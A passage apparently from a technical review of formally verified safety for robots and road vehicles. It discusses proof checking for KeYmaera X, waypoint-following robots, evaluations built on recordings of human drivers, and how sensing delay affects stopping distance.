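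If the prover KeYmaera X had a fault, it might accept a false proof. Bohrer and colleagues therefore check its results with a second prover, Isabelle/HOL. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how they built a checker for proofs exported from KeYmaera X and proved the checker correct. Later work extended verified execution to more kinds of models.

A learned driver can be used in this design, as it can behind any shield. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) apply the design to a robot that drives along straight lines and arcs from one point to the next within speed limits. They prove safety and also *liveness*, which here means that the robot can reach its next point.

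### Robots, recordings and road vehicles

Bohrer and colleagues tested the programs from VeriPhy on ordinary commercial robots, which shows that the chain from equations to machine code works on physical hardware. The four-legged robot that Cinun and Hu trained with SAFTER also ran on real courses, but its filter has no comparable proof down to the machine code.

Some results described as "real-world" don't involve a vehicle. Kamran's real-world evaluation of motorway merging uses public recordings of human drivers. Recordings contain real positions and speeds, so they test the traffic model better than invented scenes do. But they don't test whether the car's brakes, sensors and computer respond in time. Krasowski and colleagues' motorway and junction results, and those of Wang and Althoff, also come from simulations based on recordings.

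Cruise's driverless taxis faced all of these problems at once on public streets. They had no verified controller, so we can't tell from their record whether one would have done better.

Delay is also much less of a problem for a small, slow robot than for a car. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels only 10 cm during a delay of 0.2 s, and if it brakes at 1 m/s², it stops within another 13 cm. A margin of half a metre covers both distances and leaves room for sensor errors. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 6 m during the same delay and a further 56 m while braking at 8 m/s². Over that distance, it has to detect obstacles reliably, predict other people's movements and know how much grip the road offers.
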